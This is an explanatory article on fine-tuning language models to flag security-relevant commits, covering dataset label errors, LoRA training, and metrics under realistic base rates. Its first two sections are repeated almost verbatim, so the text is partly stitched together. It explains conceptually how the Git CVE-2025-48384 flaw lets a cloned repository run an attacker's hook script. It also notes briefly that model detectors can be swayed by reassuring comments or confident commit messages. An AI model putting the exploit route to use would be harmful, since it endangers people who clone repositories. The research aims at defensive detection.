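# How reliable fine-tuned language models are at flagging security-relevant code changes

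## Security-relevant code changes and how a model is trained to flag them

Programmers record changes to software in commits, which are saved sets of changes with a short message. A commit's diff lists the lines added and removed. Most commits have no bearing on security, but some fix a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), some create one by accident, and a few plant one on purpose. Researchers have tried to identify these security-relevant changes with language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large bodies of text and code. They can use a general model as its developer released it, or a specialised detector, which is a model fine-tuned for the task (trained further on a narrower set of examples).

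### A one-line fix in Git

Tobler (2025), in *config*, a commit to Git itself, the program in which most developers record their work, replaced one line of code and added 44 lines of tests. The code in question saves a setting to a file. In simplified form, with a minus for the removed line and a plus for the added one, the change reads:

```
  for each character c in the value:
-     if c is ";" or "#":
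+     if c is ";" or "#" or a carriage return:
          write the value in quotation marks
```

A carriage return is an invisible character that Windows puts at the end of each line of text. The commit looks like a minor formatting change.

dgl.cx's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025), written by the person who found the flaw, explains how cloning a Git repository could run an attacker's code. When Git reads a settings file, it drops any carriage return at the end of a line, so a value that ends in one and was saved without quotation marks loses its last character. An attacker can give such a name to the folder for a submodule, a second repository nested inside the first. Git checks the name, saves it, reads it back altered, and then writes the submodule's files to a folder that it never checked. The attacker can put a symbolic link there (a file that redirects to another location) pointing to the directory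 where Git keeps hooks, which are scripts that it runs automatically. The attacker's script then runs on the machine of anyone who clones the repository with its submodules.

To recognise the fix, a reviewer has to know how the reading function treats line endings, that a stranger controls the value, that Unix-like systems allow control characters in file names, and that Git runs hooks. The changed line shows none of this. Tobler's commit message explains most of it, but developers who fix a flaw without announcing it leave such explanations out.

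A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, and a CWE is a category of weakness. For example, MITRE's official record, *Git allows arbitrary code execution through broken config quoting* (2025), lists the flaw as CVE-2025-48384 and files it under CWE-436, for two components that interpret the same data differently, and CWE-59, for following a link to the wrong place. The benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) contains 879 CVEs but only 91 CWEs.

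### Fixing, introducing and malicious changes

Tobler's change is a vulnerability-fixing commit, or security patch. The people who most need to spot one are the teams whose products include the software and who must decide which updates are urgent. Public warnings reach them late. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) cites a median delay of 25 days between a patch and its advisory, and many fixes never receive an advisory. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw that was patched in May 2023 but did not receive a CVE until November 2024. Most affected systems were still vulnerable then, and attackers were using the flaw to take control of servers.

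A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change (accept it into the main code) is concerned instead with vulnerability-introducing commits. Reviewers' workload is growing quickly. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. Vulnerability-introducing commits are also harder to study than fixes. A fix often leaves a visible trace, such as a new check. A flaw usually arrives inside a new feature or a cleanup of old code, and it may not break any obvious security rule at that moment, as *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes. Because nobody labels the flaw when it is introduced, researchers start from a known fix and trace the repaired code back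 through the project's history. The result depends on the tracing method. For one fix in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* reports that two standard tracing algorithms identified different commits as the source of the flaw.

The maintainer of a software project has to guard against malicious commits from hostile contributors. In 2021 attackers breached the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added commits containing a backdoor, a hidden function that gives control to anyone who knows the trigger. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) distinguishes malicious commits from tampering with the finished release package and from compromising a component the software depends on. A detector that reads a project's commits can catch only the first. For example, attackers altered the packages of the file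 server vsFTPd so that the username ":)" opened full remote access, but they did not change the repository.

Even when there is a commit to read, its code does not prove the author's motive. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, earned the owner's trust with harmless commits before adding the harmful one. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, industry participants discussing the case noted that intent can only be inferred from what a commit does, and that an honest commit can also contain a vulnerability.

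## Security-relevant code changes and how a model is trained to flag them

Programmers save their changes to software as commits. Each commit has a short message and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Most commits have no bearing on security, but some fix a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), some introduce one by accident, and a few introduce one on purpose. Researchers have tried to identify these security-relevant commits with language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and code. Some use a general model as its developer released it. Others use a specialised detector, which is a model that has been fine-tuned for the task, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples.

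### A one-line fix in Git

Tobler (2025), in *config*, a commit to Git itself, the program in which most developers record their work, replaced one line of code and added 44 lines of tests. The code in question saves a setting to a file. In simplified form, with a minus for the removed line and a plus for the added one, the change reads:

```
  for each character c in the value:
-     if c is ";" or "#":
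+     if c is ";" or "#" or a carriage return:
          write the value in quotation marks
```

A carriage return is an invisible character that Windows puts at the end of each line of text. The commit looks like a minor formatting change.

*CVE-2025-48384* (dgl.cx, 2025), written by the person who found the flaw, explains how an attacker can run a script on the machine of anyone who clones a malicious Git repository together with its submodules, which are other repositories nested inside it. When Git reads a settings file, it drops any carriage return at the end of a line, so a value that ends in one loses it if the value was saved without quotation marks. One such value is the name of a submodule's folder, which is chosen by whoever wrote the repository. Git checks the name, saves it, reads it back without the carriage return, and then writes the submodule's files to a folder that it never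 checked. An attacker can put a symbolic link there (a file that redirects to another location) pointing to the directory where Git keeps hooks, which are scripts that it runs automatically. Git then writes the attacker's script to that directory and runs it.

To recognise the change as a security fix, a reviewer must know how the reading function treats line endings, that a stranger controls the value, that Unix-like systems allow control characters in file names, and that Git runs hooks. The changed line shows none of this. Tobler's commit message explains most of it, but developers who fix a flaw quietly leave such explanations out, so the reviewer has only the code.

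A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, and a CWE is a category of weakness. For example, MITRE's official record *Git allows arbitrary code execution through broken config quoting* (2025) lists a Git flaw as CVE-2025-48384 and files it under two CWEs: CWE-436, for two components that interpret the same data differently, and CWE-59, for following a link to the wrong place. One CWE can cover many CVEs. The benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) contains 879 CVEs but only 91 CWEs.

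### Fixing, introducing and malicious changes

Tobler's change is a vulnerability-fixing commit, or security patch. The teams that most need to spot one are those that use the software in their products and must decide which updates are urgent. Public warnings reach them late. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) cites a median delay of 25 days between a patch and its advisory, and many fixes never receive an advisory. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw that was patched in May 2023 but had no CVE until November 2024. By then, attackers were using it to take control of servers, and most affected systems were still vulnerable.

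A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change into the main code is instead concerned with vulnerability-introducing commits. The workload is growing quickly. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. Vulnerability-introducing commits are also harder to study than fixes. A fix often leaves a visible trace, such as a new check, whereas a flaw tends to arrive inside a new feature or a cleanup of old code. *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the flaw may break no obvious security rule when it is introduced. Because nobody labels these commits at the time, researchers start from a known fix and trace the repaired code back through the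 project's history, and the result depends on the tracing method. When Tran and colleagues ran two standard tracing algorithms on one fix in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, each algorithm identified a different commit as the source of the flaw.

The maintainer responsible for a project has to guard against malicious commits from hostile contributors. In 2021 attackers breached the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added commits containing a backdoor, a hidden function that gives control to anyone who knows the trigger. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) distinguishes malicious commits from tampering with the finished release package and from compromising a component on which the software depends. A detector that reads only a project's own commits has nothing to examine in the latter two cases. For example, attackers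 altered the release packages of the file server vsFTPd, without adding a commit, so that the username ":)" opened full remote access.

Even when a commit contains a vulnerability, the code does not establish whether the author intended it. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, earned the owner's trust with harmless commits before adding the harmful one. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) records an industry meeting where participants who discussed the case observed that reviewers can infer intent only from what a commit does, and that an honest commit may also contain a vulnerability.

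### Why most research tests functions

Few researchers test their detectors on code changes. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, shown alone, contains a flaw. Only ten papers used whole files, programs, commits or repositories.

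Habit and convenience explain much of this. A dataset builder takes a fixing commit, extracts the functions it changed, and labels the old version of each as vulnerable, which gives one input and one label per row. BigVul, built this way in 2020, holds 188,636 C and C++ functions, 5.7% of them labeled vulnerable. Later researchers reuse the dataset so that they can compare their scores with earlier ones. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025) gives this as a reason for choosing BigVul. Of the 81 papers in the survey, 53 used at least one of the same three datasets.

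Judging a function in isolation leaves out context that can determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues had two security researchers examine 300 functions labeled vulnerable. The researchers confirmed a real flaw in 151 but could not establish any of those flaws from the function's own code alone. One function in the collection divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if a caller can pass zero, but there is no vulnerability if every caller checks the number first, and the function's code is the same in both cases.

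One approach, described in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), replaces the detector's yes-or-no verdict with a conditional one that pairs each suspected flaw with the calling conditions that would make it real. This makes function-level findings checkable, but someone still has to check them.

Function labels also fail to carry over to commits. Loose and colleagues describe a commit that fixes a memory error that depends on a function's input. A function dataset labels the old function vulnerable, but if no attacker can control that input, the commit is only a precaution. A commit can also prevent a crash in a function it does not change. In one fix to Heimdal, an authentication package, the developers corrected a check in one function to prevent a crash in another.

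Yildiz and colleagues propose examining only the functions that a commit modifies and letting the model look up the surrounding code. The repositories in their benchmark average nearly 3,000 code files, so scanning every function with a large model would be impractical. Switching from functions to diffs does not by itself restore the missing context, as the Git fix shows. Loose and colleagues read a sample of the fixes that their largest model missed. Among those with a CVE, most had diffs that contained no familiar security pattern.

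### Training the detector

Fine-tuning begins with a model already trained on a large body of text and code. The researcher collects examples, each a diff or a function labeled 1 if it is security-relevant and 0 if it is harmless. For each example in a batch, the model produces a probability p that the label is 1. A formula called the loss then turns the error into a number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p when the true label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. If the model gives the Git fix a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The training software computes which direction to change each weight (an adjustable number inside the model) to reduce the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way. The cycle repeats with the next batch. Loose and colleagues used batches of 64 and trained their smaller models on the whole training set ten times.

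Nothing in this loop requires the model to find the flaw. Any feature that lowers the loss will serve, including a project's naming habits.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. That is manageable for a model such as CodeBERT, which has 125 million weights, but Ouchebara and Dupont ruled it out for an 8-billion-weight model because it needs too much graphics memory. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes some of the large matrices that hold the model's weights. To each frozen matrix W it adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so training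 starts from the original model. On RoBERTa base, an older language model, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million and got an average score of 87.2 on eight language tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA makes a detector less expensive to train and store, but not to run. After training, the operator adds BA into W, so the detector has the same size and speed as its base model. A specialised detector is therefore cheap to run only if its base model is small.

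### A score or a written verdict

A language model ordinarily continues a text. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes how researchers turn one into a classifier. They attach a small extra layer that reduces the model's internal representation of the code to one number, z, and then convert z to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). Training adjusts the layer and the model together. The user chooses how high the score must be to flag the code, and can raise that threshold until false alarms fall below a chosen cap.

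In the other form, the model writes its verdict as text. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked each model for a first line stating "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. A reviewer can check the justification, whereas a score comes without one. But a written yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so Loose and colleagues could not measure their one prompted model under a false-alarm cap. Models also sometimes give no verdict, as GPT-5.2 did in 19.3% of its answers when Cichoń and Dmitruk limited answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

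A model's written verdicts and a classifier trained on its internal activations can give different results. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested six open models on 1,000 pairs of functions, each pair showing a function before and after its security fix. The written verdicts ranked the vulnerable version as more suspect in 50% to 57% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activations did so in 81% to 82%. Ranking two versions is easier than judging one alone. The classifier's signal also followed code that patches add, so it may have learned to recognize fixes rather than flaws.

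### Counting right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues tested a detector on 241 commits, 106 of which had introduced a vulnerability. The detector combines several prompts to a general model without fine-tuning, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a vulnerability (106) | 51 true positives | 55 false negatives |
| Did not (135) | 22 false positives | 113 true negatives |

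Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 51 of 106, or 48%. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases, here 51 of 73, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 22 of 135, or 16%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals (2 × 51 true positives) / (2 × 51 true positives + 22 false positives + 55 missed cases), or 57%.

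F1 is the most common headline metric in this field, and a detector can raise its F1 by flagging more code. On a test set where half the samples are vulnerable, a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions of a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) but only weakly with how often it judged both versions correctly (0.16).

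### What narrow training is supposed to buy

Advocates of specialised detectors expect narrow training to make a model more accurate, harder to fool and cheaper to run. Ouchebara and Dupont make the case on accuracy and cost. They argue that developers can fine-tune an open model on security data more freely than a proprietary one, and that a model with 8 billion weights costs less to deploy than the largest commercial systems. In their experiments, prompting alone was ineffective, and fine-tuning made the model useful.

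Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 61 open models, including seven that their makers had tuned for security work, and the results count against the claim on accuracy. They scored each model by the share of vulnerable-patched pairs it got right minus the share it got exactly backwards, so blind guessing earns zero. The seven security-tuned models scored between −0.03 and +0.04, while the best of the 61 scored 0.22.

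A model is gullible if it changes its verdict because of a reassuring comment, a renamed variable or a confident commit message, none of which affects what the program does. In earlier experiments reported by Risse and colleagues, detectors whose training included harmless rewrites of code learned to withstand those rewrites but could still be fooled by others. This is a reason to doubt that training on thousands of real flaws would stop a model from being gullible.

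## Deciding what error rate is acceptable

A team can judge a detector only after deciding how many missed cases and false alarms it can accept. Published scores are a poor guide because most test sets have a far higher base rate (the share of real cases among everything a detector examines) than a real project does. Security fixes make up 32% of the commits in the dataset that Loose and colleagues built to match common practice. In Firefox 3, they averaged 0.85% of patches, according to *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011). At the typical rate of 39 new patches a day, that is one security fix every three days.

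### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so when real cases are rare, a detector can score well by flagging nothing. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions whose test set holds 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones. A detector that flagged none of them would be right 97.3% of the time. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, and none reached that accuracy on PrimeVul.

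F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out correctly ignored harmless commits, but it changes with the base rate. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a precision and F1 of 80% on a test set where half the commits are security fixes. Among 10,000 commits with 100 fixes, the same detector finds 80 fixes and wrongly flags 1,980 harmless commits, so its precision falls to 4% and its F1 to 7%.

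Bayes' rule gives the precision for any base rate:

```
                          recall × base rate
precision = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
            recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)
```

Precision is the share of flagged commits that are actually security-relevant. When harmless commits outnumber security-relevant ones by a hundred to one, even a small false positive rate adds many harmless commits to the flagged set, which lowers precision.

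When attacks are rare, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than real ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches networks for intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still has no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. With one attack for every 100 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

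Detectors of security fixes are much weaker than that. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, every model that Loose and colleagues fine-tuned on code alone missed at least 80% of the fixes. A recall of 20% is therefore a generous assumption for a worked example with 10,000 commits:

| | 1% are security fixes | 0.1% are security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Security fixes | 100 | 10 |
| Fixes found (recall 20%) | 20 | 2 |
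| False alarms (0.5% of harmless commits) | about 50 | about 50 |
| Precision | 29% | 4% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the commits are harmless in both columns. At the lower base rate, a reviewer reads about 26 flagged commits to find each fix.

Suppose the team wants one real find in every two alerts. Setting precision to one half in Bayes' rule gives a false positive rate of recall × base rate / (1 − base rate). The highest false positive rate that the team can allow is then:

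| Recall | 1% are security fixes | 0.1% are security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 0.81% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 1.01% | 0.10% |

A false positive rate of 0.5% is good enough if 1% of commits are fixes and the detector finds half of them, because about half of the commits it flags will be fixes. If only 0.1% of commits are fixes, that rate is too high at any recall. In 10,000 commits, a detector that found all ten fixes would still raise about 50 false alarms.

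### Counting misses under a cap on false alarms

Ding and colleagues proposed the vulnerability detection score (VD-S), which is the miss rate when the false positive rate is capped. The evaluator scores the whole test set with the detector, then finds the lowest threshold at which the detector flags no more than a chosen share r of the harmless items. VD-S is the share of vulnerable items that score below that threshold. Ding and colleagues set r to 0.5%. *Learning to Focus* (2025) used the same cap for functions, and Loose and colleagues applied the measure to commits under the name PD-S.

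A model that looks good on accuracy and F1 can do badly when its false-positive rate is capped. CodeBERT, fine-tuned and tested on the older BigVul dataset, had an accuracy of nearly 96% and an F1 of 63%, but it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions at a cap of 0.5%. On PrimeVul, the same cap allows 126 false alarms. The best of the models that Ding and colleagues trained on that dataset missed 89% of the vulnerable functions. It found about 78, so 38% of its flags were right. Precision would be lower where vulnerable functions are rarer than the 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. If they were as rare as they were in Firefox 3, the same recall and cap would give a precision of 16%.

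Evaluators usually choose the threshold using the test labels, but a team has no labels for new commits. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* lists this among the field's common pitfalls and recommends setting the threshold on separate data. Even then, the false positive rate may exceed the cap the team chose. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 245 harmless functions to set a threshold that would keep the false positive rate at or below 50%, but on their test set the rate was 52%. A cap of 0.5% would be much harder to set this way, because 0.5% of 245 functions is about one function. Keeping to such a cap takes thousands of harmless examples, preferably from the team's own projects.

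Labeling errors push the result the other way. Loose and colleagues had security experts check a sample of commits, and 7.6% of those labeled harmless were actually security fixes. If a detector recognised a fifth of these mislabeled fixes, it would flag 1.5% of the supposedly harmless commits without making any real mistakes, three times the 0.5% cap. The evaluator would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss more of the labeled fixes. The expert sample held fewer than 70 commits labeled harmless, so the 7.6% is rough, but it is large compared with the cap. Loose and colleagues therefore treat PD-S as a conservative estimate of what a detector can do.

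### Scoring a whole ranking

A detector that scores each item also ranks the items, and some measures of ranking quality don't require a threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors across test sets with different proportions of real cases. But most of the curve lies at false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice.

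Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. The evaluator goes down the list, calculates the precision at each real case, and averages those values. If the only two real cases rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the base rate, so average precision is comparable only between detectors tested on the same data.

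Zhao and colleagues report both measures on a test set of 7,270 functions, of which 322 (4.4%) are vulnerable. The systems included Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability of vulnerability for each function, and a crude baseline that ranked functions by length alone.

| | Jev 1.13 | Ranking by length |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.743 | 0.688 |
| Average precision | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 2.2% | 7.8% |
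| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 14.3% | 23.6% |

Jev has a better AUROC than ranking functions by length, but it does worse on every other measure. It separates vulnerable functions from the rest better over the whole list, but a reviewer who reads only the first few hundred functions would find more vulnerabilities by starting with the longest. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate that reviewers could handle.

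A fixed review budget is the simplest measure to explain to a manager. The evaluator decides how many items the team can read, takes that many from the top of the ranking, and counts the real cases among them. The result depends a great deal on the size of the budget. Zhao and colleagues set theirs at 4,031, the number of alerts Jev raises at its default threshold. Within that budget, their fine-tuned detector missed 16 vulnerable functions and Jev missed 39. However, the budget covers 55% of the test set, and few teams could read that much.

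The right measure depends on how the work arrives. A team that reviews a whole release at once, in a set number of hours, should use a measure based on a fixed review budget. When commits arrive one at a time and each needs an immediate decision, there is no complete list to rank, so the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate is the better measure, together with an estimate of the local base rate. Average precision suits a queue that reviewers work through from the top without knowing where they will stop. AUROC is best kept for comparing models in the laboratory, before anyone has decided how to use them.

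### Ranking, alerting and blocking

The same detector can rank a queue, raise alerts or block merges, and its false positives do more harm in each successive role. In a ranked queue, a false positive only puts a harmless commit too near the top. A false alert interrupts someone, and a false positive in a blocking check stops correct work until somebody overrides it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes limits that follow this order for static analysis tools, which examine code for errors without running it. At Google, a check that can break the build must produce no effective false positives, while a check that only comments during code review may produce up to 10%. An effective false positive is a report on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not it was correct.

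As of January 2018, Google's review platform analysed about 50,000 changes a day. A detector that blocked changes with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have stopped around 250 safe changes daily. No detector described so far comes close to the accuracy required to block changes.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how much time a missed case would waste. Checking an alert is worthwhile if the precision multiplied by the time lost to a miss exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and learning late about a minor fix wastes two hours. The precision then has to exceed 12.5%, so the detector in the worked example is worth using at the 1% base rate but not at 0.1%. If the miss is a backdoor that takes 2,000 hours to clean up, one real find in 8,000 alerts would be enough.

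Missing a backdoor does great harm, but backdoors are far rarer than fixes. If one commit in a million is malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% raises about 5,000 false alarms per million commits, which take 1,250 hours to check. At a recall of 20%, the expected saving is only 400 hours. Checking the alarms is worthwhile only if the detector has a high recall or a much lower false positive rate.

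The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a flag. Loose and colleagues note that a system that installs updates automatically can act on any change that looks relevant to security, since an unnecessary update does little harm. If each flag goes to an expert or starts an expensive patching process, the team needs some confidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw. They recommend that researchers state which kind of fix their labels capture and which kind their system is meant to find.

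### How many false alarms developers tolerate

Most of the evidence on acceptable error rates comes from companies' experience with static analysis. Google tried three times between 2006 and 2011 to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a bug finder for Java, routinely. Few engineers looked at the first version, a dashboard of nightly results. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Many of the warnings described real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix. Google then posted the results as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because effective false positives (warnings that developers chose not to act on) had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

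The platform that followed gives reviewers a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for any analyser rises above 10%, the team switches it off until its author has improved it. In early 2018 reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. Those 250 complaints amount to one for every 200 changes, or 0.5%, which is also the PrimeVul cap. But at Google there were about 20 findings that reviewers wanted fixed for each complaint, whereas the detector in the worked example raises 50 false alarms for at most 20 finds. Clicks also undercount dissatisfied developers, who can ignore a comment without pressing either button.

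About once a week, someone complained about a check on a text-formatting function, and the check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to say what the function accepts. A classifier that returns only a score has no message to rewrite, so developers may dismiss its correct flags too.

Other companies set similar targets. TechBeacon, a technology site, reports that Facebook aimed for a fix rate of 70% to 80%, and that the rate for one analysis rose above 70% after the team showed its results on each code change. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, recommend reporting problems during code review, when developers are most likely to fix them. Companies track fix rates because they have few other measures. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, explains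 that precision and recall can't be computed for industrial code because nobody knows the true number of flaws in it.

*Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) is more tolerant of errors. It puts false positives at very roughly 20% for any significant tool, and adds that correct but uninteresting reports usually outnumber them. It still considers static analysis far more efficient than other ways of finding bugs, because the owner of the code can quickly dismiss an irrelevant report. People who do not know the code take longer, which is a problem for a team that monitors outside projects' commits, since its reviewers are rarely the owners.

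These limits come from house rules and experience, so they do not establish when developers elsewhere would stop reading. Linux kernel developers disagreed widely in 2026 about a single tool, an automated reviewer that Gushchin (2026) announced in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. The tool prompts a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looks for bugs of every kind. It found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. False positives were much harder to measure, and Gushchin asked for a vetted set of bug-free commits to test against.

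*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, describes an argument about Sashiko's hit rate. The maintainer Andrew Morton put it at about 60%, and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this counted reviews, not comments. The article's sample from the memory-management mailing list has 466 findings in 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contained just one real bug each, about a quarter of the comments would be right. About one review in five also raised bugs that were there before the patch. Those reports may be correct, but they leave the patch's author to deal with a problem the patch didn't cause.

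In May the maintainer Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected to the number of false positives and misleading comments. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, replied that the ext4 file system's developers had tried sending the tool's reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer, found the noise low enough, and decided to copy the reviews to their whole mailing list. A developer posting as pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, had already suggested that the reports were worth reading for developers writing complex changes, who could get a second opinion before troubling a maintainer, but were not yet ready for maintainers.

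## Choosing the training data and the training method

A detector's ability to meet a cap on false alarms depends first on its training labels. Few researchers label functions one by one, because the work is slow and difficult even for experts. Most large datasets instead get their labels from a simple rule that is often wrong.

### How a fixing commit becomes a label

According to Ding and colleagues, the BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul datasets draw on commits that fix vulnerabilities, collected from public sources including the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue of CVEs. The datasets label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable, and the new version and the unchanged functions as harmless.

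This rule can mislabel functions because developers fixing a flaw also update tests, tidy nearby code and adjust the functions that call the repaired one. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), developers also sometimes spread one fix over several commits, so a function may still be vulnerable in the version that the rule labels harmless.

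Ding and colleagues measured how often the rule fails. They drew 50 functions labeled vulnerable from a dataset, and three of the researchers read the commit message, both versions of each function, the CVE description and any developer discussion. The three decided by majority vote whether each function was vulnerable. Ding and colleagues took the figures for the four datasets named above from an earlier audit that used the same method.

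| Dataset | Source of the labels | Vulnerable labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Experts checked each function | 94% |
| PrimeVul, NVD rule | Stricter rule | 92% |
| PrimeVul, single-function rule | Stricter rule | 86% |
| DiverseVul | Fixing commits | 60% |
| CVEfixes | Fixing commits | 52% |
| CrossVul | Fixing commits | 48% |
| BigVul | Fixing commits | 25% |
| Devign | People chose the commits, the rule labeled the functions | 24% |

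In samples of 50 functions, SVEN and the better PrimeVul rule differ by a single function, but the gap between either of them and BigVul is far too large to be chance. Some of the mislabeled functions were part of a flaw that spanned several functions, so none was vulnerable alone. Others had changed only to stay consistent with the repair, or for reasons unrelated to security, such as spacing. Devign did badly even though its builders paid human annotators, because the annotators decided which commits were about security, often wrongly, and the rule then labeled every function in those commits.

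Researchers who examined four leading datasets in 2023 similarly found that between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels taken from real projects were inaccurate, and between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates.

Duplicates inflate test scores because a model can memorize functions from its training set. In Ding and colleagues' random split of CVEfixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set. In the public split of BigVul, 12.7% did. BigVul also contains identical functions with opposite labels, because a later commit replaced the version that an earlier one produced. Even without copies, a random split can put one function from a commit in the training set and another in the test set, so the model is tested on one part of a repair after training on another.

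### What later datasets corrected

PrimeVul (2024) merged the four commit-based datasets in the table and relabeled them with two stricter rules. One rule labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that the fixing commit changed. The other labels a function vulnerable if the NVD's description of the flaw names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function there. Ding and colleagues dropped every commit that satisfied neither rule. They also removed copies that differed only in spacing, and split the data by date so that models train on older commits and are tested on newer ones. This left 6,968 vulnerable functions from 755 projects. Repairs that change many functions are less likely to satisfy either rule, so the dataset probably overrepresents small, self-contained flaws.

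Later dataset builders used language models to review code changes. For CleanVul, a model rated each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability, so that the builders could discard test updates and cleanups. *TitanCA* (2026) describes this dataset as a mix of automatic rules and model checks. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) introduced TitanVul, which has 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. One model examined the diff, the commit message and the CWE, and a second model criticised its findings. The builders also checked more than 1,000 pairs by hand for a separate test set, but found this too expensive to do for training data. Another technique in use, according to *Beyond True or False* (2026), is to run a static analyser on the code and keep the label only if the tool can find the flaw. This presumably favours the kinds of flaw that such tools already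 catch.

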